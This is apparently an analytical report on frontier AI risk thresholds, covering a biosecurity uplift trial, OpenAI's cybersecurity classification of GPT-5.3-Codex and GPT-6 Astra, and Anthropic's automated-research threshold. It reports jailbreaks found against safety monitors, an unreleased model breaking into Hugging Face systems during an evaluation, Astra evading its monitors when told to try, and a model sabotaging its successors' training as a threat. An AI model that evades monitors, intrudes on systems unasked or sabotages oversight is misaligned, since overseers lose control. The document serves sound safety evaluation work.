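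Researchers also disagree about how much protection a lack of laboratory experience provides. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock, Mak and four colleagues at SecureBio (2026) argue that biosecurity professionals rely too heavily on inexperience to prevent misuse. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose unfamiliar failures. They think the simplest routes to misuse require only the basic skills. The trial's cell culture results support their claim about how quickly people can learn. The DNA and virus results support it less, since more than 80% of participants failed each task after eight weeks, though Rodriguez and colleagues' analysis suggests that bad advice caused some of those failures.

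### Novices or experts

A more basic objection to the trial is that novices are the wrong people to study. Someone with training in biology knows what to ask a model and can recognise a wrong answer, so experts are likely to benefit from a model's new ability before novices do. By the time a trial detects a large effect on novices, models may have been helping more skilled people for a year or more. Past attackers were often not novices. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees working on its weapons, and American investigators attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a government biodefence researcher.

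The main reply is that there are far more novices than experts. If one person in a million wanted to cause mass death, there would be about 300 such people among 300 million Americans, but on average only 0.2 among 200,000 people with biology doctorates. Novices could then pose the greater total risk even if each had a much smaller chance of success. This assumes that experts are no more likely than anyone else to want to attack, and that novices have some realistic chance of succeeding. The trial provides evidence only about the second assumption.

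Both sides may be overlooking people between novices and experts. The same review suggests that users with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. They far outnumber experts, and they are similar to the group Anthropic's threshold covers, people with basic technical training.

If the objection is right, it counts against the thresholds as well as the trial. OpenAI's High threshold is about novices, so a developer that waited for proof of novice uplift would apply its safeguards after more skilled users had become more dangerous. That would be a reason to act before there is proof, or to set a threshold that refers to skilled users.

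Trials with experts would be harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit and differ greatly from one another, so a small trial could easily end up with unequal groups. One solution is to have each expert do two matched tasks in random order, one with AI and one without, and compare each expert's two results. Researchers would also have to decide what counts as success in original research, and they would need stricter oversight. No one appears to have published an expert laboratory trial on anything like Active Site's scale.

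### What a trial costs, and when to run one

Luca Righetti, a senior author on the trial, described its lessons in a post for METR. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Righetti thinks the scarce resource is people who can run a trial well, rather than money, because good benchmarks cost comparable amounts. He puts one leading virology benchmark at $0.4 million and a broader set of biology tests at $2.9 million, and models outperform experts on most such tests within months. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so testing an additional model is fairly cheap once the participants are in place.

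The trial's length is a more serious problem. Developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new frontier models came out during the trial. A company that used a trial like this to decide whether to release a model would have had to delay the launch by many months.

Righetti therefore proposes running trials on a separate schedule, about twice a year at first and more often later. Developers would still use quick benchmarks for each release, and the trials would show how much those scores mean in practice. If a trial showed that a model was more dangerous than its developer had thought, the developer would tighten the safeguards.

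Righetti thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable for a model whose weights are private, if misuse is unlikely. He says the proposal fails if the developer cannot roll back the release, the possible harm before the next trial is too great, or the next trial is too far away. A developer cannot roll back the release of an open-weight model such as gpt-oss. Even for a hosted model, rollback is only partial, because tighter safeguards cannot take back instructions that someone has already received.

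Researchers would also have to publish trial results faster. Active Site's participants finished on 22 August 2025, and the paper appeared almost six months later. With that delay, even two trials a year would mostly provide results for models that developers had already replaced.

Righetti's other main proposal is to build safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed, as Anthropic and OpenAI had in effect done in 2025. He distinguishes when a company should start developing safeguards from when they must work reliably. Classifiers probably take months to develop, so a company that waited for a trial to find large uplift would have to rush them or delay its release. Using them early also gives developers time to find weaknesses and block fewer harmless scientific questions. On this view, the safeguards complement trials by limiting risk during the months a trial takes.

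Active Site has committed to repeating its trial but does not seem to have published a second one. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues were still writing about what future trials with more advanced models might find. After seeing the 2025 results, the median forecaster in Parry and colleagues' survey expected 7% of an AI group to complete the core sequence in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. A trial the size of Active Site's would be too small to distinguish either figure from the 6.6% who completed it with only the internet.

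## GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-6 Astra

Active Site's laboratory trial was slow and expensive, and its result still left room for disagreement. A developer can test whether a model can break into computer systems by letting it try, as OpenAI did in August 2026 with a new model called Astra. OpenAI first announced that it could not rule out that Astra had crossed its most severe cybersecurity threshold, and 25 days later it concluded that Astra had. None of the developers that made precautionary classifications in biology in 2025 appears to have confirmed one.

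OpenAI has two cybersecurity thresholds, and a model can reach each of them in two ways.

| Route | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out attacks | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | Devises and carries out new strategies for whole attacks on hardened targets, given only a general goal |
| Finding flaws | Automates the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations | Finds unknown flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems and builds working exploits of every severity, without human help |

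A hardened target is a system strengthened against attack, and an exploit is a working method for taking advantage of a flaw. The full definition of High covers any model that removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", and OpenAI gives the two routes as the main examples.

### Two models below High

OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for long programming tasks, in November 2025. Before testing it, the company had studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding advanced flaws, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to attack on a large scale or avoid notice. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) pairs these skills with three tests: a set of professional-level hacking puzzles; CVE-Bench, which uses real flaws in web applications; and Cyber Range, a set of simulated networks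 that the model must attack from beginning to end.

OpenAI would consider a model High only if it did well on all three, and even that would not prove that the model was High. The simulated networks had no defenders who might notice an attack, and they lacked the clutter that makes the right path harder to find in a real network.

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 76% of the puzzles, up from 27% for GPT-5 in August, but fell short of OpenAI's thresholds for the puzzles and for CVE-Bench. Irregular, a security company that tested the model for OpenAI, found no improvement over GPT-5. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved nine of 17 medium challenges and none of the six hard ones, whereas GPT-5 had solved 11 medium challenges and one hard one.

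Differences in elicitation probably explain part of this disagreement. The model's main advance was that it could keep working coherently after filling its context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once. OpenAI let it use up to ten windows in its own tests, while Irregular had little time to experiment with the feature. The Safety Advisory Group recommended against classifying the model as High, but also asked for harder tests, faster work on safeguards, and proper elicitation when outsiders test OpenAI's models.

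On 10 December, OpenAI said in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that it was "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach 'High'". This applied only to its preparations, not to how it classified models. Eight days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.2-Codex and judged it below High.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) reports that the new model was the company's best yet at the puzzles and slightly better than its predecessor on CVE-Bench. But it still made occasional mistakes, which OpenAI considered incompatible with large-scale attacks. Irregular used the longer working memory this time and recorded success rates of 79% on simulated network attacks and 80% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 37% and 41% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a month earlier. The published results do not show how much of the increase came from the better model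 and how much from better elicitation.

### Treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High

GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, was the first model to reach OpenAI's marks on all three tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says that there was no definitive evidence that the model had reached High, but that OpenAI could not rule it out. The company used nearly the same words in its biology classifications.

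| Test | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional hacking puzzles | 76% | Higher | Same as GPT-5.2-Codex |
| CVE-Bench | Slightly below 87% | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range, 15 scenarios | 9 | 8 | 12 |

The margin on CVE-Bench, the benchmark that had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below the threshold, was very small. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, or 102 attempts, so three percentage points amount to about three attempts. OpenAI does not publish the score it requires, but that score apparently lies between 87% and 90%.

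The model improved much more on Cyber Range. It completed a scenario that depended on an unreliable connection, which none of its predecessors had managed, and in two others it exploited weaknesses that the designers had left in the test by mistake. However, OpenAI counted a scenario as passed if the model succeeded once in 16 attempts, so a pass is good evidence that the model can complete the scenario but weak evidence that it can do so consistently.

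Irregular's results were less worrying. GPT-5.3-Codex did better than GPT-5.2-Codex on simulated network attacks (86% against 68%), slightly worse at finding and exploiting flaws (72% against 75%) and about the same at evading detection. It solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long, multi-stage operations. But the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours, so shorter tests may have understated what it could do.

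With evidence this mixed, OpenAI would have found it about as hard to defend rating the model below High as rating it above. The assumption seems right to me, because clearing the model on the basis of three failed attempts on one benchmark would have meant relying on that benchmark far more than its designers intended.

The question seems to have remained open. OpenAI used the same wording when it treated its next model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, as High, although that model passed one fewer Cyber Range scenario. By September 2026 the company had stopped using the puzzles and CVE-Bench because its models could solve nearly all of the problems in them.

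### Limits on users and access for security workers

Few people have a legitimate need for help with dangerous pathogens, but security workers look for flaws and test exploits every day. They ask a model many of the same questions an attacker would, so OpenAI could not block all cybersecurity requests without hindering the people who defend computer systems.

OpenAI divided requests into three groups. The model would answer low-risk questions in full, even if an attacker could also use the answers. It would refuse to help with plainly harmful actions, such as stealing data from someone else's system. The middle group contained high-risk requests that served both attackers and defenders, such as searching for flaws on a large scale.

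For this middle group, OpenAI relied more on monitoring users than on blocking them. Anyone who logged in had access to the advanced abilities by default. Frequent users had to verify their identity through Trusted Access for Cyber, a new programme for authorised security testing, malware research and similar work. OpenAI could also send suspicious requests to a less capable model, or restrict and ban accounts. It continued to monitor members of the programme and could revoke their access.

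Tests of these safeguards gave limited reassurance. On deliberately difficult examples, the main monitor caught 89% of the dangerous answers, but only 24% of the answers it flagged were dangerous. In 1,375 hours of attacks on the monitor, testers found six complete universal jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. It worked on 78% of a set of prohibited requests when testers allowed up to 200 attempts at each.

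OpenAI did not consider these findings a reason to delay the launch. It argued that new jailbreaks would be hard to discover, that people who used one would still face account monitoring, and that it could patch any that became public. This argument is reasonable for attackers who need the model for a long campaign, since OpenAI would have many chances to notice them, but weaker for attackers who need only a few good answers.

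OpenAI was less cautious about its own use of the model. Its framework could be read as requiring safeguards for internal use of any model with High cyber capability. The company wrote that this wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require them only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, but admitted that it had no robust tests for the ability. So OpenAI took precautions with outside users because it could not rule out the danger, but for internal use it waited for evidence that its tests were poorly suited to provide. It did monitor internal use, but only after the fact, which it acknowledged would not prevent harm.

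### Astra and the Critical threshold

In the months after February, OpenAI treated its models as High and argued that they were below Critical. Its argument for GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, rested on attempts to attack the browsers Chromium and Firefox. OpenAI reported that the model found flaws and some of the building blocks of an exploit, but did not produce a complete exploit on its own "under the conditions tested".

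Astra's early results were too strong for that argument to apply. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Astra having reached the Critical threshold. It had come to this conclusion the night before, based on tests from the previous few days and expert assessments. Astra was still in development, but OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for Critical models at that stage too.

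OpenAI listed several measures it was taking straight away:

- It moved Astra's testing into isolated environments with restricted access to networks and tools.
- It strengthened the encryption and protection of the weights.
- It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements.
- It monitored every use of Astra as an agent, including in training, with software that read the model's reasoning and alerted staff who could interrupt it.

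It also planned to have government agencies and safety organisations test the model, and to give outside testers recommended security controls for doing so.

Some of this urgency came from an incident in July, when another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. OpenAI had already paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks because of the incident. Astra's delays therefore had two causes, and OpenAI has not published how much each contributed.

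### The evidence that settled it

On 1 September, OpenAI wrote that Astra met the Critical threshold. Benchmarks alone could not have established this. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop exploits for known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs, but some of those flaws were old enough to have been in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and exploited that instead.

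OpenAI therefore assembled a new set of 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

The strongest evidence, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), came from attempts on widely used software. Experts gave Astra a browser and an operating system, the source code for both, standard research tools and a goal. It could use the web and divide the work among up to 64 copies of itself. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research.

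After 29 hours, Astra had a working browser exploit that let it run commands outside the browser's protective isolation. The experts then discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections. They asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. In the operating system, Astra found several previously unknown flaws and used one to gain full control from an ordinary user's account, all within 12 hours.

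Irregular also found a large improvement when it tested Astra. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. It solved nine of ten challenges on CyScenarioBench, where GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none in February. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

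This evidence does not exactly match the definition of Critical, which requires exploits in "many" hardened systems. OpenAI describes complete successes against one browser and one operating system. It has not said how many would count as "many", or which of the two routes it thought Astra had met, though most of the published evidence concerns finding flaws. Irregular may also have meant something stricter by "fully hardened", and its tests ran without the internet access that OpenAI allowed. The definition's wording may be part of the problem, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that most of the framework dated back to 2023.

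OpenAI still had to use its judgement, but on a much narrower question than in its biology cases. It already knew that Astra could write a working exploit for a well-defended browser, and had to decide whether Astra's successes were broad enough to meet the threshold. Outsiders cannot yet check those successes in detail, because OpenAI is withholding the product names and methods while the affected systems may remain unpatched.

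### Why a few weeks were enough

In cybersecurity, testers can let a model attempt the dangerous task itself. If it breaks into a browser in an isolated laboratory, that is direct evidence that it could break into the browsers people use at home, because the software is the same. In biology, testers have to rely on substitutes such as harmless viruses and written questions.

The result is also fairly clear because an exploit either works or doesn't, and a computer can often check by looking for hidden text that only a successful attacker could reach. Mistakes are also easy to correct. When OpenAI's experts found that they had used the wrong version of the browser, they needed another 12 hours. If Active Site had made a comparable mistake, it might have had to recruit new participants and start again.

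Repeating the tests costs little. According to OpenAI, Irregular spent an average of $5.90 to $32.80 on computing for each success by GPT-5.2-Codex in December 2025, depending on the type of challenge. These figures exclude the work of designing the challenges, which probably costs much more, but testers can reuse them on the next model.

The Critical threshold was also easier to test because it concerns what a model can do without human help. OpenAI therefore needed no human subjects, whereas its High threshold for biology depends on what novices can do with a model's help.

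OpenAI's tests for Critical ability in biology also run on computers and produce clear scores, but experts would still debate what a passing score meant. In one test, a model predicts how changes to a protein affect its function, and in another it predicts how well bat coronaviruses enter cells, using results that scientists have not yet published. OpenAI treats these tests as stand-ins for designing a dangerous pathogen. Astra scored below the provisional mark on all four, but the company said it expected to revise the marks as it learned more.

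Computer-based testing also had not settled whether GPT-5.3-Codex met OpenAI's High threshold. The tests used simulated networks without defenders, whereas the threshold referred to real, large-scale operations. OpenAI might have learned more by giving the model a long, supervised attempt on real software, as it later did with Astra.

The quick answer also depended on Astra's success. In the earlier notation, *m* ≥ *T* is enough to show that a model has crossed the threshold, however much ability the testers missed. If Astra had failed to break into the browser in 41 hours, OpenAI would have had to ask whether it might have succeeded in 80, or with better tools. OpenAI had faced the same kind of question with GPT-5.6 Sol.

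### What the early assumptions bought

OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February, which gave it about six months of practice before it had to deal with a possible Critical model. By then it had monitors, a system for handling suspicious accounts and a way of vetting security workers. It says it strengthened the safeguards with each launch. For example, for GPT-5.6 it added classifiers that check patterns inside the model for signs that it is about to produce something harmful. If OpenAI had waited for proof that a model was High, it might have had to build much of this during the summer, while also responding to the July incident.

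The second assumption mattered more because this time the danger turned out to be real. During the 25 days between the announcement and the finding, Astra already had the abilities that would lead OpenAI to call it Critical, or abilities close to them. If OpenAI had waited for its experts to finish, staff could have kept using the model in environments that did not meet the new security requirements, and its weights could have been less well protected against theft.

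The assumption caused some delay and led OpenAI to pause some internal work. But OpenAI could expect an answer within weeks, so even a mistaken assumption would have caused limited disruption. In biology, a developer that makes the same assumption may have to accept the consequences for as long as it offers the model.

### What confirmation changed

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after announcing that it met the threshold. The finding did not delay the release, because the company had been preparing for it since early August. Under its framework, the safeguards were enough if they sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI concluded that they did.

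Access was much narrower than it had been in February. Most users could get help with defensive tasks such as checking code for flaws, but OpenAI blocked them from using the model to create exploits. It gave the advanced abilities first to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to vetted defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. Individual members had to turn on extra account security.

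In OpenAI's tests, Astra with its ordinary safeguards completed 2.4% of requests for an exploit that demonstrates a flaw. With Daybreak Blue access, it completed 92%. For authorised attack exercises, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Daybreak Blue members still could not get help with everything. In a broader test of unrestricted cyber requests, Astra fully completed only 3.5%.

Other safeguards applied to everyone. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber requests designed to get around its training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Many of these prompts had been developed against earlier models, so they probably exaggerate the improvement. Four outside firms looked for jailbreaks and found none serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks, which the company says it addressed.

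OpenAI also had to guard against the possibility that Astra could break into well-defended systems without being asked, a risk the July incident had made clear. The company extended its internal monitoring to outside users. Software now monitors Astra's reasoning and actions while the model uses tools, and can pause or stop the work. OpenAI warned that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate tasks, including ones with no obvious connection to security.

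OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade the internal monitors when testers told it to try, and that it is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Astra was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security rules in OpenAI's tests, so the company was relying partly on the model's good behaviour and partly on monitors that it could sometimes evade.

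OpenAI would probably have needed most of these safeguards even if it had still been unable to rule out Critical in September. The finding mainly removed the option of doing less. If the tests had shown that Astra was below the threshold, the company could have offered its cyber abilities more widely and dropped some restrictions on its development. Testing also uncovered flaws in the browser and the operating system, which an assumption could not have done. OpenAI had Astra write reports and patches for the flaws it had found, and sent the findings to the maintainers.

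When OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, it could still argue that the model was incapable of the more serious harms covered by Critical. It cannot make a similar argument for Astra, which was confirmed as Critical, because OpenAI's framework has no higher level. The case for Astra's safety in cybersecurity therefore rests on the safeguards and on the model's behaviour. Any later model that is better at hacking will also be classified as Critical, however much more dangerous it is.

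## Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

Most of OpenAI's new safeguards for Astra were meant to stop outsiders from misusing it. Anthropic has a threshold for models that can do AI research. The danger from these models arises mainly inside the company, so filtering customers' requests doesn't prevent it. Such a model could help its developer build more capable models faster than people can test and protect them. If it had harmful goals of its own, it could also sabotage the training or testing of its successors.

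### How the wording changed

Anthropic added an AI research threshold to its policy in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. A model would reach the lower threshold, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate entry-level AI research. It would reach the higher one if it could dramatically speed up "effective scaling", the combined growth in computing power and in the efficiency of algorithms.

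AI R&D-4 required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic had in place from May 2025. It also required an affirmative case, a written argument identifying the most immediate risks from models pursuing harmful goals and explaining how the company had reduced them.

Anthropic replaced both levels with a single threshold when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. It revised the wording in April and again in July.

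| Policy | What crosses the threshold | What Anthropic attaches to it |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, lower level | A model that can fully automate entry-level AI research | ASL-3 security and an affirmative case about misaligned models |
| February 2026 | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one | Planned security, monitoring and alignment work; outside review of heavily redacted risk reports |
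| July 2026 | Models that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or a doubling of the pace of AI progress that plausibly owes much to automation | The same |

The April revision clarified that a model would cross the threshold by doubling the rate at which AI improves, not by doubling researchers' productivity, as some readers had thought. Suppose that in a normal year computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold, so that effective scale grows ninefold. At double the rate, two years of growth fit into one, and effective scale grows 81-fold (9 × 9).

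Doubling the rate of progress usually requires much more than doubling researchers' productivity, because extra research effort cannot speed up everything. As a simple illustration, let *u* be the factor by which AI multiplies researchers' output, and suppose progress speeds up by a factor of *u*^λ, where λ is between 0 and 1 and is smaller when other things, such as the supply of chips, limit progress. If λ is 0.5, AI has to quadruple researchers' output to double the rate of progress.

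In July, Anthropic also said it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools only offset a slowdown elsewhere and kept progress steady, however large their contribution. It excludes this case because it wants the threshold to capture the start of self-reinforcing acceleration, which it admits has "proven difficult to operationalize".

### Observed or expected

Under the July wording, a forecast can be enough to meet the threshold. Anthropic counts progress as dramatically faster if it can "observe or expect" a doubling of the pace, measured against both the rate it would have expected without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it had sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to further acceleration.

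Including forecasts makes sense because, if AI progress starts to accelerate itself, a developer that waits to measure a doubling may have little time left to prepare. But the policy does not specify how far ahead the company should look or how confident it must be, and outsiders cannot easily check what a company expects.

They can compare it with what the company tells investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz read the company's October share-sale filing as describing a business plan based on using AI to build better AI, and warning that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it failed. A company with that plan could hardly claim that it doesn't expect AI to speed up its research.

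The new wording also moved the burden of proof, which the 2024–25 policy had put on the claim of safety. Under the July policy, the company considers the AI research threshold met "if we determine" that one of the conditions holds. The words "expect" and "plausible" make that easier to determine, but if the company is undecided, the threshold does not count as met.

### From tests to staff surveys

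Anthropic at first relied heavily on automated research tasks, but its models soon became too good at them. According to a LessWrong post by wunan, the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, reported that the model scored close to the maximum on all the company's AI research tests. The card also reported a survey in which heavy users of the model at Anthropic estimated how much it increased their productivity. The median estimate was a twofold increase, and the mean was over threefold. Sceptics in the discussion cited an earlier METR study in which people overestimated how much AI sped up their work.

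Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had not crossed its AI R&D-4 threshold. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, this judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees because the model was too capable for the existing tests. Anthropic admitted that ruling out the threshold was getting harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

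By spring, the survey answers had risen to a productivity gain of about four times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objected that readers could not interpret the figure for Claude Mythos Preview without knowing what the company had asked or how long people had spent answering. If Anthropic did not think the survey meant much, Redwood Research wanted it to say so or stop publishing the number. In the illustration above, a true fourfold gain would put the company exactly at the threshold if λ is 0.5 and below it if λ is smaller, so even an accurate survey would not settle whether Anthropic had reached the threshold.

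Records of actual work also measure researchers' output rather than the rate of progress. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output under several standard economic models. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagreed with him.

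METR had trouble with its own tests too. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities of public models were also getting harder to measure.

### Risk reports without a verdict

When it launched Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, whether or not the model had crossed AI R&D-4. Crossing that threshold would have required much the same kind of argument. The promise was therefore a precaution similar to the company's ASL-3 activation, although Anthropic still formally judged each model to be below the threshold.

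Anthropic had already piloted a risk report in 2025. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers that report, which was on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and in which Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage as very low but not negligible. The 2026 policy requires broader risk reports every three to six months. Each must explain how capable the models are, what protections Anthropic has in place, whether it thinks it has crossed any thresholds, and why the benefits justify the remaining risk.

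In its first such report, in February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but not the argument. It thought the staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse and poorly framed, and it found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

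METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the report. It was reassured by its own tests of Opus 4.6 and by the fact that, in the three months since launch, no one had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field of research. A lack of public reports is reassuring only after a release, and it would be much weaker evidence for a model that Anthropic used only internally.

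### What the August report left out

In August, Anthropic still judged that it was below the threshold, though SiliconANGLE quoted the company as being "less confident in this assessment" than before. The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

The private report was less definite. Its central estimate of the speed-up was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

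METR was right about this, because no available method can distinguish 1.97 from 2, yet a reader of the public version could have thought there was a comfortable margin. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Under the old burden of proof, Anthropic would have found it very hard not to treat them as if they had.

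### METR's estimate of the speed-up

METR published that review on 5 November alongside a much larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR placed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free for the analysis.

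METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale. The estimate depends considerably on how METR analysed the data.

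| Analysis of the index | Speed-up since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Range across other reasonable choices | 1.1–2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Only the first explanation would be a reason to doubt the doubling.

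METR's rough guess was that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If that share applies to the increase above the old rate, a company moving at twice its old speed would be moving at about 1.2 times its old speed without AI. METR thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. But Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up, and that it saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

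These findings match the policy's conditions fairly well. The measured speed-up is about two, automation is a plausible cause, and METR expected it could continue. The match is imperfect because METR compared recent progress with one earlier period, while the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate without significant help from AI. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, and progress on messier work may be slower.

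Outsiders cannot check the rest of METR's case because Anthropic, though it let METR state its main conclusions freely, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is a serious reason, since publishing methods for faster AI research could worsen the problem the threshold is meant to address. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the redactions included METR's analysis of bottlenecks, which bears most directly on what to expect next.

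The hidden evidence may not make the case much stronger. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems and unreleased models.

Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who read her colleagues' report alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company seemed to have already crossed the threshold.

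### The November declaration

Five days after METR's report, Anthropic amended its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that American companies file before selling shares to the public, to say that it had met the threshold. The company wrote that the decision was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than on what it had observed from current models.

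In November 2026, Anthropic formally declared the threshold met. The declaration was about where its research was heading, while the earlier precautionary classifications concerned what a model might already be able to do. Anthropic did not have to say whether any existing model had doubled the rate of progress, the point on which METR and the August report had differed.

The forecast may have given Anthropic a sound way to act without settling whether the number was 1.9 or 2.1. It may also have let the company avoid conceding that it might have crossed the threshold by July. The declaration does not show how much METR's findings influenced it.

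### What the declaration requires

Under the July policy, crossing this threshold makes a model "highly capable", a term with two sets of consequences.

If a risk report covers a highly capable model, and the public version leaves out information that a reasonable outside researcher would need to judge the risk, Anthropic must give a nearly complete version to at least one independent reviewer. The reviewer then publishes an assessment, which Anthropic asks them to do within 30 days. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, the outside body that also receives the reports, must approve the reviewers, who may have no financial interest in the company. Reviewers must keep confidential information secret but can otherwise publish what they like, including criticism.

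The other set of consequences could delay development, but only in certain circumstances:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it must make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, and delay work as needed until it can.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind, it must match their overall protection, again delaying if necessary.

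Neither case seems likely to have applied in November 2026. OpenAI was too close a competitor for the first, and nobody had published strong evidence that every leading company had good safeguards. In the most likely case, a close race in which some developers are careless, the policy requires no delay, though Anthropic says it remains free to pause and would strongly consider it.

The policy also lists work that Anthropic plans to do at this threshold. The company wants to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for sabotage or suspicious behaviour by staff and models. It also plans to test its models systematically for harmful goals and do ambitious research into protecting their weights from the best-resourced attackers. Anthropic publishes detailed targets for work like this in a roadmap and describes them as goals, not hard commitments.

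Anthropic's recommendations for the industry go much further. It says each developer should make a strong argument that even states could not steal and misuse its model weights, and that no insider, including the chief executive, could misuse its models. Anthropic does not promise to meet these standards on its own, for competitive reasons.

The declaration therefore changed little immediately, because Anthropic was already publishing risk reports and METR was reviewing them. Outside review, which had mostly been voluntary, became compulsory for heavily redacted reports.

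### Whether a report can do the work of a filter

A filter blocks requests without anyone making a new decision each time, and testers can measure how often it fails, but a risk report affects a model only if somebody reads it and decides to act. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make that decision. They need the board's and the trust's approval only if the argument relies heavily on the risk that other developers would pose anyway.

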